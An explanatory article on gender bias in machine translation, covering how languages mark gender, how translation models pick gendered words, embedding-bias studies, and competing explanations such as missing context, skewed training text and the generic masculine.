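# Gender choices in machine translation and whether word embeddings amplify stereotypes

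## How languages mark gender and how a translation system picks a word

Languages differ in how often they mark whether a person is a man or a woman, so a machine translation program, which translates text automatically, regularly has to choose a gender that the original doesn't indicate. English "doctor" covers both women and men, while Spanish has "doctor" for a man and "doctora" for a woman. When a program's choices are systematically skewed, researchers call this gender bias in machine translation. *Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues, 2021) recounts an early complaint, made in 2014 by the historian of science Londa Schiebinger. She had run one of her interviews through a commercial system, and the output repeatedly referred to her with masculine pronouns, although the text contained several feminine mentions. *A decade of gender bias in machine translation*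 (Savoldi, Bastings and colleagues, 2025) found 133 papers on gender in machine translation in the field's main archive.

One popular explanation for stereotyped translations is word embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent words. The idea is that embeddings absorb the associations in the training text, and the translations end up more stereotyped than that text or the society behind it. Whether this is right depends partly on grammar and partly on simple arithmetic.

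### What the languages require

In a grammatical gender language, such as Spanish or German, every noun has a gender, and articles, adjectives or verbs must match it. A notional gender language, such as English, marks a person's gender mainly in pronouns and in a few nouns like "actress". A genderless language, such as Turkish, doesn't mark gender in pronouns or through agreement, though it still has words for "sister" and "brother".

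| Language | Of a man | Of a woman | Words that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | He is a good friend. | She is a good friend. | he/she |
| Spanish | Él es un buen amigo. | Ella es una buena amiga. | él/ella, un/una, buen/buena, amigo/amiga |
| German | Er ist ein guter Freund. | Sie ist eine gute Freundin. | er/sie, ein/eine, guter/gute, Freund/Freundin |
| Turkish | O iyi bir arkadaş. | O iyi bir arkadaş. | none |

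In Spanish and German everything but the verb changes. Spanish speakers often drop the pronoun, which still leaves three marked words.

Some languages don't fit neatly into one type, so *A Language Index of Grammatical Gender Dimensions* (Gygax, Elmiger and colleagues, 2019) uses five groups where most authors use three. Norwegian and Dutch nouns have genders, but both languages mostly use a single word for a teacher of either sex. Basque is similar to Turkish in how it treats gender, but has a few gendered forms.

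Problems arise when a system translates from a language that marks gender less into one that marks it more. English "he" and "she" both become "o" in Turkish, but to translate "o" back into English, the system has to supply a gender. The Finnish pronoun "hän" also covers both "he" and "she". When Savoldi and colleagues entered two sentences with "hän" into DeepL and Google Translate in February 2025, they got back "He is a doctor. She is a nurse." Translating English into Spanish can require even more choices. "The professor helped the kid" mentions two people of unstated gender, and Spanish has "profesor" or "profesora" for the professor and "niño" or "niña" for the kid, besides newer non-binary forms in -e.

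Human translators run into the same problem. Daphne du Maurier never reveals in *Rebecca* whether the cook is a man or a woman, and translators into five grammatical gender languages made the cook one or the other. (A neutral wording is sometimes available.)

Grammatical gender is distinct from a person's gender. For objects, it is only a matter of grammar. The moon, for example, is masculine in German, feminine in French and neuter in Greek. For people, the two usually match, but German "Mädchen" (girl) is neuter. Gygax and colleagues explain that words close to it tend to be neuter too, while a pronoun further along may follow either the noun ("es", it) or the girl ("sie", she). French "sentinelle" (sentry) is feminine even when the sentry is a man, and so are its article and adjective, as in "la sentinelle est fatiguée" (the sentry is tired). Measuring gender in translations by counting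 feminine articles would therefore misclassify a male sentry as a woman.

Masculine forms are ambiguous because speakers also use them for mixed groups and for people whose gender they do not know, a convention called the generic masculine. A Spanish "el doctor" is therefore weaker evidence than an English "he" that somebody assumed the doctor was a man.

### From text to numbers

A neural translation system first splits its input into subword tokens, which are words or pieces of words that the model treats as single units. Frequent words are usually single tokens, while rarer ones are split into several. One system may represent "doctora" as one token, and another may represent it as "doctor" and "a".

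The model then replaces each token with its embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer design behind most current systems, used lists of 512 numbers. At this stage, "doctor" has the same embedding in every sentence, whoever the doctor is.

The model takes in the rest of the sentence through an operation called attention. For each position, it computes a weighted sum of vectors (lists of numbers) that represent the tokens in view. Harvard NLP's *The Annotated Transformer* (2018) explains line by line how the weights are computed. Each token has three vectors, called a "query", a "key" and a "value". The model multiplies one token's query with the keys of the others, scales the results, turns them into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to mix the values. After many layers, the vector at the position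 of "doctor" also reflects the neighbouring words. People sometimes call these later vectors embeddings too, which causes confusion because a fixed entry in a table and the output of dozens of layers are very different possible sources of a stereotype. Here "embedding" means the fixed entry, and the later vectors are called internal states.

Two arrangements of layers matter for translation. In the encoder-decoder design, one stack of layers (the encoder) processes the source sentence and a second (the decoder) produces the translation token by token. The decoder draws on the source through a special attention layer, and at each position it outputs a probability for every token in the target vocabulary (*Introduction to Transformers*, 2023). A decoder-only model has a single stack that continues whatever text it is given, so to get a translation, one includes the source in that text. For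 instance, in *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026) gave two such models an instruction to translate from English into Italian, then the English sentence, then the word "Italian" and a colon, and the models continued the text from there.

The large language models that now lead translation are mostly of this second kind. "The training text" also means something different for them than for dedicated systems, which train on many sentences paired with their translations. Language models train mostly on text in one language at a time, with paired sentences added later, if at all.

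Results from WMT, the yearly competition for translation systems, show how far the lead has grown. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the 36 entries in 2025 used large language models, and that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the other models in 14 language pairs. On the 2026 test set, *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026) reports scores of 89.5 out of 100 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol and 66.5 for the commercial service Microsoft Translator. The judges were themselves language models, so the size of the gap deserves some caution. When people judged the translations in 2026, human translation from scratch came first, according to a reanalysis of that evaluation in *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026). Systems with high overall scores can also still have trouble with gender. Kocmi and colleagues list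 gender choice and agreement among the things that the best systems of 2025 got wrong in particular language pairs.

### "The doctor finished early"

Suppose a system has to translate "The doctor finished early" into Spanish. This is a gender-ambiguous source, meaning it gives no information about the gender of the person mentioned. The system might split it into the tokens "The", "doctor", "finished", "early" and the full stop. Two good translations are "El doctor terminó temprano" and "La doctora terminó temprano". Spanish also has "médico" and "médica", which present the same choice of gender.

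The verb is the same in both versions, so only the article and the noun show gender. Because the article comes first, the system chooses the gender when it produces "El" or "La", before it produces a word for "doctor".

When the model is about to produce that first token, its internal state is a vector, h. Every token in the vocabulary has an output embedding, u. The model multiplies h and u number by number and adds up the products, which gives the dot product h·u. Some models also add a fixed bias term b for each token ("bias" in the engineer's sense of a constant). The result is the token's score. To get from scores to probabilities the model applies a function called softmax: it raises the number e to the power of each score and divides by the total over the whole vocabulary. With m for the masculine form and f for the feminine:

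p(m) = exp(h·u_m + b_m) / Z

p(f) = exp(h·u_f + b_f) / Z

Z is the total, and it is the same in both lines. It drops out when one probability is divided by the other. Taking the logarithm leaves the log-odds of masculine over feminine:

log [p(m) / p(f)] = h·(u_m − u_f) + (b_m − b_f)

This holds for any model that ends in such a scoring step and a softmax, as long as each form is a single token. "El" and "La" usually are, because they are common words.

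This example uses invented numbers, with three-number vectors instead of hundreds and no bias terms. Suppose the output embedding of "El" is (1.0, 0.5, 0.9) and that of "La" is (1.0, 0.5, −0.3). The first two numbers match, as expected for words with the same function, so the difference is (0, 0, 1.2). If h is (2.0, 1.0, 1.5), the log-odds of "El" over "La" are 1.5 × 1.2 = 1.8. Since e to the power of 1.8 is about 6, "El" is about six times as probable as "La", or 86% against 14% if these are the only two options. If other tokens together have 10% of the probability, the figures become 77% and 13%, but the ratio does not change.

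Other sentences give other values of h. The table varies only its third number, and every figure in it is made up.

| Source | Third number of h | Log-odds | "El" | "La" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor finished early | 1.5 | 1.8 | 86% | 14% |
| The nurse finished early | −1.0 | −1.2 | 23% | 77% |
| The doctor finished her shift early (weak effect of "her") | 0.5 | 0.6 | 65% | 35% |
| The doctor finished her shift early (strong effect of "her") | −2.0 | −2.4 | 8% | 92% |

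The difference u_m − u_f is the same in all four rows because the output embeddings of "El" and "La" are fixed once training ends. Any difference between the doctor and the nurse must therefore come through h, which depends on the input embeddings and every layer above them. When a model makes a stereotyped choice, one that follows the occupation when a gender cue is absent or ignored, the occupation has shifted h. A masculine default, the tendency to use the masculine whatever the occupation, would look like a constant push toward the masculine, from the bias terms or from a part of h that hardly varies. A system can have both, and one translated sentence is not enough to distinguish them.

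"Embeddings" can mean the input embeddings or the output embeddings, which score the candidate words. The model in *Attention Is All You Need* uses one shared table for both. Lecture slides from Charles University explain that the table is shared because both sets of numbers represent words in the same space. With a shared table, the model uses the same numbers for "La" when it chooses between "El" and "La" for the doctor as it does for "la mesa" (the table) and every other feminine noun. Much of what training puts into those numbers comes from nouns for objects such as furniture.

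The last two rows show the effect of a gender cue, a word in the source that settles the person's gender. In "The doctor finished her shift early", "her" is a gender cue if the shift is the doctor's own, which is the natural reading. An encoder processes the whole sentence before the decoder starts. In a decoder-only model, the vector for "doctor" can't reflect "her", which comes later, but the position that produces "El" or "La" comes after both words and can draw on both. So in either design, "her" can change h before the system picks the article. In the third row, it more than doubles the probability of "La", from 14% to 35%, but "El" is still more likely. A system can therefore respond to the cue and still get the doctor's gender wrong. The error is also hard to spot from the Spanish alone, because "her shift" becomes "su turno", and "su" can equally mean "his" or "her". If the article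 and noun are masculine, nothing else in the sentence contradicts them.

Decoding then turns these probabilities into one output text. The simplest method picks the most probable token, feeds its embedding back into the model, and repeats. Once "La" is chosen, it becomes part of the context for the next step and makes "doctora" very likely. If "doctora" is split into two tokens, its probability is that of "doctor" times that of "a" given "doctor". The formula above then covers only one token at a time, so one adds the logarithms of the token probabilities to score the whole word.

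With the invented probability of 86%, a system that always takes the most probable token writes "El doctor" in every one of 100 translations. With the same embeddings, a system that drew tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities would write it in about 86.

Present-day systems often use a more elaborate process. For the 2026 competition, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, had a language model generate a pool of candidate translations for each passage, then had language models compare the candidates in pairs and vote for a winner. The final "El" or "La" then depends on the models that judge the candidates as well as on the log-odds of the model that wrote them. Kanojia and colleagues chose among candidates by automatic quality scores and found that about 145 of 3,277 selected documents were in the wrong language,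 mostly fluent Russian or Ukrainian where the task called for Kazakh, Belarusian or Armenian. They did not look at gender, but a selection step that can get the language wrong could presumably skew the choice of gender too.

### Amplified compared with what

Savoldi and colleagues note in their survey that AI researchers commonly treat bias as a divergence from some ideal or expected value. Somebody therefore has to choose that value. Amplification here means an output more skewed toward one gender than a stated baseline, and three baselines are in use. If the baseline is the training text, a system amplifies when it makes doctors masculine more often than that text does. If the baseline is the workforce, it amplifies when men make up a larger share of the doctors in its translations than of employed doctors in a chosen country and year. If the baseline is an equal split, any departure from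 half and half counts, even if the system matches the proportions in its training text exactly.

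## The case that embeddings amplify stereotypes

The popular explanation combines four separate claims, and it fails if any one of them fails. In its strongest form it runs:

1. The target language demands a gender that the source doesn't give.
2. The embeddings tie occupations to genders, so that "nurse" lies closer to "she" and "engineer" closer to "he".
3. When the source has no gender cue, the system chooses according to that tie.
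4. The output is therefore more skewed than the text the system learned from.

The baseline here is the training text, not the workforce or an equal split.

The best argument that embeddings worsen a skew, rather than just pass it on, is that they let a model generalise. Suppose a training text mentions only ten perfusionists, who run heart-lung machines, and that five are women and five are men. The word appears in the same contexts as "surgeon", so training gives the two words similar numbers. If most surgeons in the text are men, "perfusionist" picks up a masculine lean that is absent from the sentences about perfusionists. If this happened with thousands of rare occupations, the translations could end up more skewed than the text. The example is invented and the mechanism is plausible, but evidence is needed to show how much this happens in practice.

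### Before embeddings

Londa Schiebinger's early complaint was about Google Translate, not embeddings. Schiebinger (2014) attributed the problem to frequency, since "he" is more common on the web than "she". In American English books, masculine pronouns outnumbered feminine ones by about four to one at the peak in the 1960s, and by about two to one when she wrote. In the summer of 2012 she raised the problem with Google and several language-processing experts at a workshop at Harvard, and after about twenty minutes they said they could fix it.

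She explained the reasoning in more detail in Mètode's *Interview with Londa Schiebinger*. If "he said" appears four times as often as "she said", a system is right more often when it picks "he said". A system that always followed this rule would amplify the imbalance even without embeddings, because "she said" makes up one in five of those phrases in the text but would never appear in the output.

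Raw pronoun frequency can't explain stereotyped choices. A system that relied on it alone would use "he" for a nurse as well as for a doctor, but systems have translated the Finnish "hän" as "he" for a doctor and "she" for a nurse. Something must connect the occupation to the gender. In July and August 2016, two groups of researchers published evidence that word embeddings contain such a connection.

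### A direction for gender

In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) examined a public set of embeddings that the program word2vec had learned from Google News articles. Each embedding is a vector of 300 numbers. The researchers kept 26,377 common words and phrases and scaled their vectors to length one. The dot product of two such vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

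To find gender in these numbers, the researchers took ten pairs of words, including she–he, woman–man and Mary–John, and subtracted one embedding from the other in each pair. The ten differences varied, partly because words can have uses unrelated to gender ("man the station", "to grandfather a regulation"). The researchers then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. A single direction, which they called the gender direction, g, accounted for most of the variation, far more than in a comparison with random vectors.

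The dot product w·g then measures how far a word w leans toward one gender. Across 327 occupations, the average lean, ignoring its sign, was 0.08. Vectors scattered evenly in 300 dimensions would average about 0.05, so the typical occupation leans only modestly. Along the simpler she-minus-he direction, the most feminine occupations were homemaker, nurse and receptionist, and the most masculine were maestro, skipper and protege. American crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped each occupation was correlated moderately with the projections (0.51). A second set of embeddings, made from web pages with a different method called GloVe, ranked the occupations much as the first did (a correlation of 0.81), so the pattern is not specific to one collection of news stories.

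Bolukbasi and colleagues also explain why simple counting would miss the stereotype. People write "male nurse" several times more often than "female nurse" because they mention what is unusual, so a count of neighbouring words would make "nurse" more masculine than "quarterback". Embeddings reflect the wider contexts in which words appear, and they associate "nurse" with women. This supports the idea that embeddings carry associations across from related words. It also makes amplification harder to establish, because someone has to decide which statistic to use as the measure of the text's skew.

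The study's best-known result concerns analogies. The researchers scored every pair of words x and y by how closely the difference between them matched the difference between "she" and "he":

score(x, y) = cos(she − he, x − y), if the distance between x and y is at most 1; otherwise 0

The distance limit keeps out pairs of unrelated words. Ten crowd workers judged each of the 150 best pairs. At least half of them found a gender stereotype in 29 pairs (19%), such as nurse–surgeon and sewing–carpentry. They rated 72 pairs as appropriate, such as queen–king.

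The researchers then removed the gender component from every word that they considered neutral:

new w = (w − (w·g)g) / ‖w − (w·g)g‖

The double bars denote the length of a vector, so the division restores length one. In an invented example with two numbers per word, if g is (1, 0) and "nurse" is (0.6, 0.8), subtraction leaves (0, 0.8) and rescaling gives (0, 1). A further step adjusted pairs like "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that a neutral word such as "babysit" is equally far from both. After this correction, the workers found stereotypes in 6% of the best 150 pairs. The answer to "he is to doctor as she is to what?" went from "nurse" to "physician", and scores on standard tests of embedding quality barely changed.

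The analogies are weaker evidence than they look. The closest match is often "doctor" itself, but the usual procedure excludes it as an answer, as Bolukbasi and colleagues note in an appendix. "Nurse" was therefore only the best answer among the remaining words. The projections don't have this problem.

The drop from 19% to 6% also depends on the test. Kaneko and Bollegala (2019), in *Gender-preserving Debiasing for Pre-trained Word Embeddings*, applied the same correction to GloVe embeddings from Wikipedia. Each question in their test presents four word pairs, including one that differs in gender by definition, like waiter–waitress, and one that reflects a stereotype. The embeddings favoured the stereotyped pair in 10.9% of cases before the correction and 9.5% after it. Re-encoding the embeddings without trying to remove gender lowered the figure to 8.2%.

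The abstract of the 2016 paper states that the widespread use of embeddings "often tends to amplify these biases". The paper supports this with a thought experiment about web search. Somebody searches for a computer science PhD student at Carnegie Mellon University, and two students' pages are identical except for the names John and Mary. Because the embeddings place computing terms closer to male names, the search engine ranks John's page higher. Bolukbasi and colleagues call the example hypothetical, and they did not run such a search or translate any text.

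### The association test

The second study, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), adapted the Implicit Association Test from psychology. The test measures how quickly people sort words into categories, on the theory that they sort faster when they associate the categories with each other. The study replaced reaction times with cosine similarity between word embeddings.

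Take a set A of male words ("man", "male") and a set B of female words ("woman", "female"). The association of a word w with them is

s(w, A, B) = average of cos(w, a) over A − average of cos(w, b) over B

If "engineer" has an average cosine of 0.30 with the male words and 0.20 with the female ones, its score is 0.10. If "nurse" has 0.15 and 0.35, its score is −0.20. (These figures are invented.) The test then compares two equally large sets of target words, X and Y:

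d = [average of s over X − average of s over Y] / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

To test whether chance could explain the result, one divides the target words into two equal sets in every possible way and counts how often the difference exceeds the original.

Caliskan and colleagues used GloVe embeddings pretrained on 840 billion tokens of web text. Male names were closer to career words than female names were, and female names were closer to family words, with an effect size (d) of 1.81. Female words were also closer to the arts than to mathematics (1.06) or science (1.24). For comparison, the effect size for associating flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones was 1.50.

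Dividing by the standard deviation keeps d from exceeding 2. A value of 1.81 means that the two sets of names hardly overlap, but the underlying cosines could differ by a lot or a little. According to *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024), later work by Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that the test systematically overestimates bias. The test is also purely relative. If "engineer" scored 0.30 and "nurse" 0.10, d would be positive even though both words lean masculine. Whether "nurse" leans masculine or feminine could matter a great deal for a translation system that has to choose "he" or "she" for a nurse.

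In the finding most relevant to translation, Caliskan and colleagues used a slightly different formula to measure how strongly the words for 50 occupations were associated with female terms. They compared the results with the percentage of women in each occupation in the United States in 2015 and found a correlation of 0.90. This is strong evidence that embeddings tie occupations to genders, but not that they exaggerate those ties. A correlation shows whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together, so it would still be 0.90 if every word's gender association were twice or half as strong. Caliskan and colleagues describe such associations as "veridical", meaning that they reflect how men and women are actually distributed over careers.

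They do use the word "amplify", but in another sense. They write that GloVe and similar methods "substantially amplify the signal found in simple co-occurrence probabilities", comparing them with earlier pilot studies in which raw counts gave much weaker results. So an embedding makes an association easier to detect. This fits the argument about generalisation, but nobody had yet compared a system's output with its training text.

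### Languages in which spoons have a gender

Both studies dealt with English. Bolukbasi and colleagues left other languages to future work, and the method doesn't carry over easily. A noun's embedding reflects the words around it. In Spanish, "cuchara" (spoon) is feminine and appears with "la", "una" and feminine adjectives, just as "enfermera" (female nurse) does. A gender direction computed from "ella" minus "él" can therefore pick up grammar as well as social associations, and make "cuchara" look feminine. The same method in German could make "Löffel" (spoon) look masculine, because the noun is masculine. "Enfermera" would look feminine even if half the nurses in the text were men, because the word means a female nurse.

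McCurdy and Serbetci (2017) reported that embeddings in languages with grammatical gender are also biased, and Zhou and colleagues (2019) used two gender directions where Bolukbasi and colleagues had used one. *Gender Bias in Multilingual Embeddings and Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Zhao, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2020) instead compares the masculine and feminine forms of each occupation. It measures how far the masculine form lies from masculine words like "él", and how far the feminine form lies from feminine words like "ella". Each distance is one minus the cosine, averaged over ten such words. The bias score is the absolute difference between the two distances, averaged over 257 occupations. If "doctor" were 0.50 from the masculine words and "doctora" 0.60 from the feminine ones, the difference for that pair would be 0.10.

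The scores were 0.080 for Spanish, 0.083 for English, 0.094 for French and 0.108 for German. Turkish, in a simplified analysis, scored 0.072. The Spanish and English scores are close but measure different things. English has one word, "doctor", which goes into both halves of the formula, so the score shows how much more closely that word is associated with one gender than the other. In Spanish, the score shows whether "doctora" is as closely associated with "ella" as "doctor" is with "él". Zhao and colleagues found that feminine occupations tended to lie further from the feminine words than masculine ones did from the masculine words. This asymmetry is different from the stereotype that nurses are women and doctors are men, and it might partly reflect how rarely the text uses some feminine forms.

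Two further results make these scores hard to apply to translation. In every language, the largest gaps came from occupations with two forms in English, like "waiter" and "waitress". The smallest came from words like "doctor" and "teacher", which have one form in English, so a translator into Spanish has to choose the gender. The score also changes with the coordinate system. It rose from 0.080 to 0.089 when the researchers mapped the Spanish embeddings into the English space, a common way to make two languages comparable, and fell to 0.063 when they mapped them into the German space.

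The association between occupations and genders is well supported for English words, but in Spanish or German it is hard to separate from grammatical agreement. For translation from English into Spanish, this suggests looking for the stereotype mainly on the English side, in the embedding for "doctor" and in how later layers use it. The embeddings in all these studies (word2vec, GloVe and Zhao and colleagues') come from separate programs, whereas a translation model usually learns its own embedding table during training. That table probably contains such associations too, but these studies did not measure it.

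### From embeddings to translations

Later authors filled these gaps by citing other work. Farkas and Németh (2020), in *How to Measure Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, state that Google Translate has used word embeddings since 2016, "which explains why it was found to exhibit gender bias". They cite Bolukbasi and colleagues and a piece by Olson to support the claim that embeddings tend to absorb stereotypes. They describe word embedding as the model behind Google Translate, although it is only one component of such a system. Their experiment compared English translations of Hungarian sentences with workforce figures and a survey. Such an experiment can show that the output is skewed, but not which part of the system skewed it.

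Prates, Avelar and Lamb (2018), in *Assessing Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, are more cautious. They cite the drop from 19% to 6% and infer that "a similar technique could be used to remove gender bias" from Google Translate, if there is any. Kaneko and Bollegala write that biased embeddings "in turn bias the down-stream NLP applications" that use them, including translation, but their experiments test only the embeddings. They also cite Bolukbasi and colleagues as having shown that embeddings amplify unfair gender biases, although that claim, made three years earlier, rested on a hypothetical search for a PhD student.

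| Work | The target language demands a gender | Embeddings tie occupations to genders | The system uses that tie | The output is more skewed than the training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bolukbasi and colleagues | Not discussed | Tested in English | Hypothetical, for web search | Hypothetical, for web search |
| Caliskan and colleagues | Not discussed | Tested in English | Inferred from examples of translations | Not claimed |
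| Kaneko and Bollegala | Not discussed | Tested in English | Asserted | Cited from Bolukbasi and colleagues, about embeddings |
| Prates and colleagues | Doubted, since English can stay neutral | Cited | Inferred | Compared with the workforce only |
| Farkas and Németh | Asserted | Cited | Inferred | Compared with the workforce and a survey only |

Zhao and colleagues came closest to testing whether a system uses the gender associations in its embeddings. They trained models on one language, applied them to another, and found that the models treated the genders unequally. They traced this to both the embeddings and the task's training data, though the task was not translation.

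The dates also fit the explanation poorly. If Google Translate began to use embeddings in 2016, they can't be why it called Schiebinger "he" before her workshop in 2012. Embeddings could still explain stereotyped choices, as opposed to masculine defaults like that one, but the best-known example of a stereotyped choice may be just as old. Caliskan and colleagues drew attention to the Turkish sentences "O bir doktor. O bir hemşire", which Google Translate turned into stereotyped English. *Investigating Gender Bias in Turkish Language Models* (2024) classes this as a case of statistical machine translation, which Google used before it switched to neural networks. Caliskan reported in *Artificial Intelligence, Bias, and Ethics* that ChatGPT later translated the same sentences as "He is a doctor. She is a nurse". If the 2024 paper is right, the stereotype was there before embeddings and persisted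 after they arrived. Both the old and new systems learned from text that people had written.

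## The rival explanations from missing context, skewed text and the generic masculine

If translations were already stereotyped before systems used embeddings, something other than embeddings can cause the stereotyping. Researchers have pointed to missing context, skewed training text and the generic masculine, none of which requires a fault in how a model represents words.

### Missing context

The Spanish for "cup" is "copa" if the cup is a trophy and "taza" if it holds coffee, so a translator needs context to choose between them. In *The Exacerbation of (Grammatical) Gender Stereotypes in English–Spanish Machine Translation*, Ondoño-Soler and Forcada (2022) treat "doctor" and "doctora" as the same kind of choice. They argue that when nothing in the sentence shows which form is right, a system uses the one that was most common in its training text.

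Context goes missing both in training and in use. Dedicated translation systems usually train on sentence pairs in shuffled order. A Spanish translator may have written "la doctora" because the previous sentence named a woman, but the system never receives the two sentences together, so it can learn only how often each form occurs from such pairs. It then translates new text one sentence at a time, so it cannot use a name from two lines earlier. Even a cue within the sentence may not help, because the system may have had too few examples to learn what the cue means, or may fail to recognise it in an unfamiliar form. Ondoño-Soler and Forcada connect both failures to attention, and expect the system to fall back on the most common form in these cases too.

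Some simple arithmetic shows how this leads to amplification. Suppose that 70% of the translations of a noun in the training text are masculine, and that the sentences contain no cue. Training penalises a model for giving a low probability to the word that the human translator used. If the model gives the masculine form a probability of p, its average penalty is

−0.7 log p − 0.3 log (1 − p)

If 70% of the training translations of a certain kind of sentence use the masculine, the training loss is smallest when the model gives the masculine a probability of 0.7. A well-trained model is therefore calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match the actual proportions, and it has not yet amplified the skew. But if the system always outputs the likelier form, it writes the masculine in 100% of these sentences.

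Developers have a good reason to build systems that always choose the masculine. Doing so agrees with the human translator 70% of the time, whereas choosing at random, with a 70% chance of the masculine and a 30% chance of the feminine, would agree only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

Some sentences do contain cues, of course. Let c be the share of sentences with a cue and m the masculine share of the noun's translations, and assume for now that m is the same with and without a cue. If the system gets every cued sentence right and uses the masculine in all the others, then

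masculine share of the output = c × m + (1 − c)

If a fraction c = 0.4 of sentences contain a gender cue and a fraction m = 0.7 of the training text is masculine, the masculine share of the output is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 = 0.88, even though the model's probabilities are perfect. If the feminine form is more common, the system uses it wherever there is no cue, and the masculine share is only c × m.

| Masculine share in the training text | Sentences with a cue | Masculine share in the output |
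|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0% | 100% |
| 70% | 40% | 88% |
| 70% | 80% | 76% |
| 51% | 40% | 80% |
| 95% | 40% | 98% |
| 30% | 40% | 12% |

For a mostly masculine noun, the masculine share increases by (1 − c)(1 − m), where c is the share of sentences with a gender cue and m is the share of the noun's uses that are masculine. The increase is largest for nouns that are only slightly more often masculine than feminine, and small for those that were already nearly always masculine. It also shrinks as cues become more common, so a system that translates whole documents should amplify less, because it can use cues such as a name two lines earlier.

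A system that falls back on the most common translation of a noun favours whichever gender is in the majority. In the text that Ondoño-Soler and Forcada examined, that was the masculine for 86 of 88 pairs of English and Spanish nouns, and "nurse" as "enfermera" was one of the two exceptions. With those frequencies, the system would use the masculine for almost all of the nouns but still translate "nurse" as feminine. This single rule would produce what looks to a user like a masculine default combined with a stereotype.

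The assumption that m is the same with and without a cue is probably wrong. Savoldi and colleagues cite a corpus search by Romaine that found 155 phrases like "woman doctor" or "lady doctor" and only 14 of "male doctor". If writers point out women more often than men, women will be overrepresented in the sentences with cues. If only half of the cued sentences are masculine, the sentences without cues must be 83% masculine for the total to stay at 70%, and the output is then 80% masculine instead of 88%. Under the original assumptions, the output rises to 91% masculine if the system misses a quarter of the cues and uses the masculine in those sentences too.

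### How often is the context missing?

Ondoño-Soler and Forcada took sentence pairs from the training text of a public English–Spanish system, ten each for "nurse", "engineer", "scientist", "researcher" and "lawyer", and reversed the gender of the Spanish noun and the words that agree with it. In a sentence about scientists and rising sea levels, for example, the translation became "las científicas" (female scientists). They then asked 16 people, mostly professional translators and translation graduates, whether they could think of a context in which the changed noun would be a correct translation. If they could, the English sentence presumably doesn't rule out the other gender.

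After the researchers dropped one faulty item, 49 sentences remained. At least half of the translators accepted the reversed gender in 39 of them (80%), but all 16 accepted it in only six (12%). Agreement between translators was low, at 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. The unanimous figure is a very strict minimum, because it excludes any sentence for which even one translator couldn't imagine a suitable context. Some translators may also have rejected "las científicas" because Spanish normally uses the masculine for general statements about scientists, a reason unrelated to cues in the English.

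So context is often missing, but the test doesn't give a reliable value for c. Ondoño-Soler and Forcada also didn't report how the system translated these sentences, which would have shown whether it falls back on a default where the translators found no cue.

Ondoño-Soler and Forcada's data on "teacher" allow a comparison that doesn't involve gender. Spanish has "maestro" and "profesor", each with a feminine form. In 1,000 sentences from the training text, human translators had used forms of "maestro" 598 times and forms of "profesor" 402 times. The system used them 623 and 366 times, and chose something else in the other 11 sentences. It used the more common word slightly more often than the translators had, as expected from the argument. Putting these numbers into the formula gives a c of about 92%, as if the system had a usable cue in nearly every sentence. But it had already seen these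 sentences in training, which made the task unusually easy. Ondoño-Soler and Forcada also compared genders this way, and found that the system nearly always used the majority gender more often than the translators had.

Embeddings may still play a role in the missing-context explanation, because a model has to store somewhere that "enfermera" is the usual translation of "nurse". But in this account the stored association is accurate, and the exaggeration comes from always picking the likelier form.

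### Skewed text

A simpler explanation is that systems reproduce patterns in their training text, where women appear less often than men or in different roles. Savoldi and colleagues give the example of Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings that researchers often use to train translation systems. Women speak only 30% of its sentences because the parliament itself was skewed toward men. This imbalance affects grammar directly, since "I am tired" in Spanish is "estoy cansado" when a man says it and "estoy cansada" when a woman does.

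Text also lags behind society. Ondoño-Soler and Forcada point out that women appear as housewives and unpaid carers more often in older texts than in recent ones, and a large training collection may include decades-old documents. If, to use invented figures, engineers were masculine in 95% of the training text but 85% of working engineers today were men, a system that reproduced its text exactly would amplify the imbalance in the workforce without adding to the one in its text. This is why Ondoño-Soler and Forcada object to studies like that of Prates and colleagues, which compared translations with American employment figures.

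Skewed text can explain why translations turn nurses into women and engineers into men, but not, by itself, why the output would be more skewed than the text. If a system only repeated its text, a gender used 70% of the time there would also be used 70% of the time in the output. Even matching that share seems hard, because the system would need cues that identify the right 30% of cases or would have to choose at random. The explanation therefore works best together with the previous one, with the fallback increasing the share of whichever gender the text favors. Savoldi and colleagues also conclude that data alone does not explain why models exaggerate the inequalities in it.

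### The generic masculine

A masculine form in a translation may be a generic masculine, as when a system translates "the engineers" as "los ingenieros". The Real Academia Española, Spain's language academy, defends this usage. Someone who reads the output as a statement about men may, as Ondoño-Soler and Forcada put it, "unfairly blame machine translation for gender biases".

*Neutral is not fair enough* (Spinelli, Chevrot and Varnet, 2023) illustrates the ambiguity of the French masculine plural with the sentence "J'ai trente-quatre étudiants en cours, dont seulement sept sont des étudiants" (literally, "I have thirty-four students in class, only seven of whom are students"). The first "étudiants" refers to everyone in the class, and the second refers only to the men.

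A training collection mixes writers who use the masculine for mixed groups with others who write "profesores y profesoras" when they mean both. It is often impossible to tell from an isolated sentence with "profesores" which kind of writer produced it. The generic masculine also raises the share of masculine forms in the text. Suppose a text mentions individual male doctors 40 times, individual female doctors 30 times and mixed groups of doctors 30 times, using the masculine for the groups. Men make up 57% of the individuals, but 70% of the forms are masculine. A system that falls back on the most common form uses the 70% figure.

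The generic masculine can't explain "enfermera", since under that convention a nurse of unknown gender would be "enfermero". It also fits a sentence about engineers in general, such as "Engineers earn more than they used to", better than one about a particular doctor, such as "The doctor finished early", because the writer probably knew that doctor's gender.

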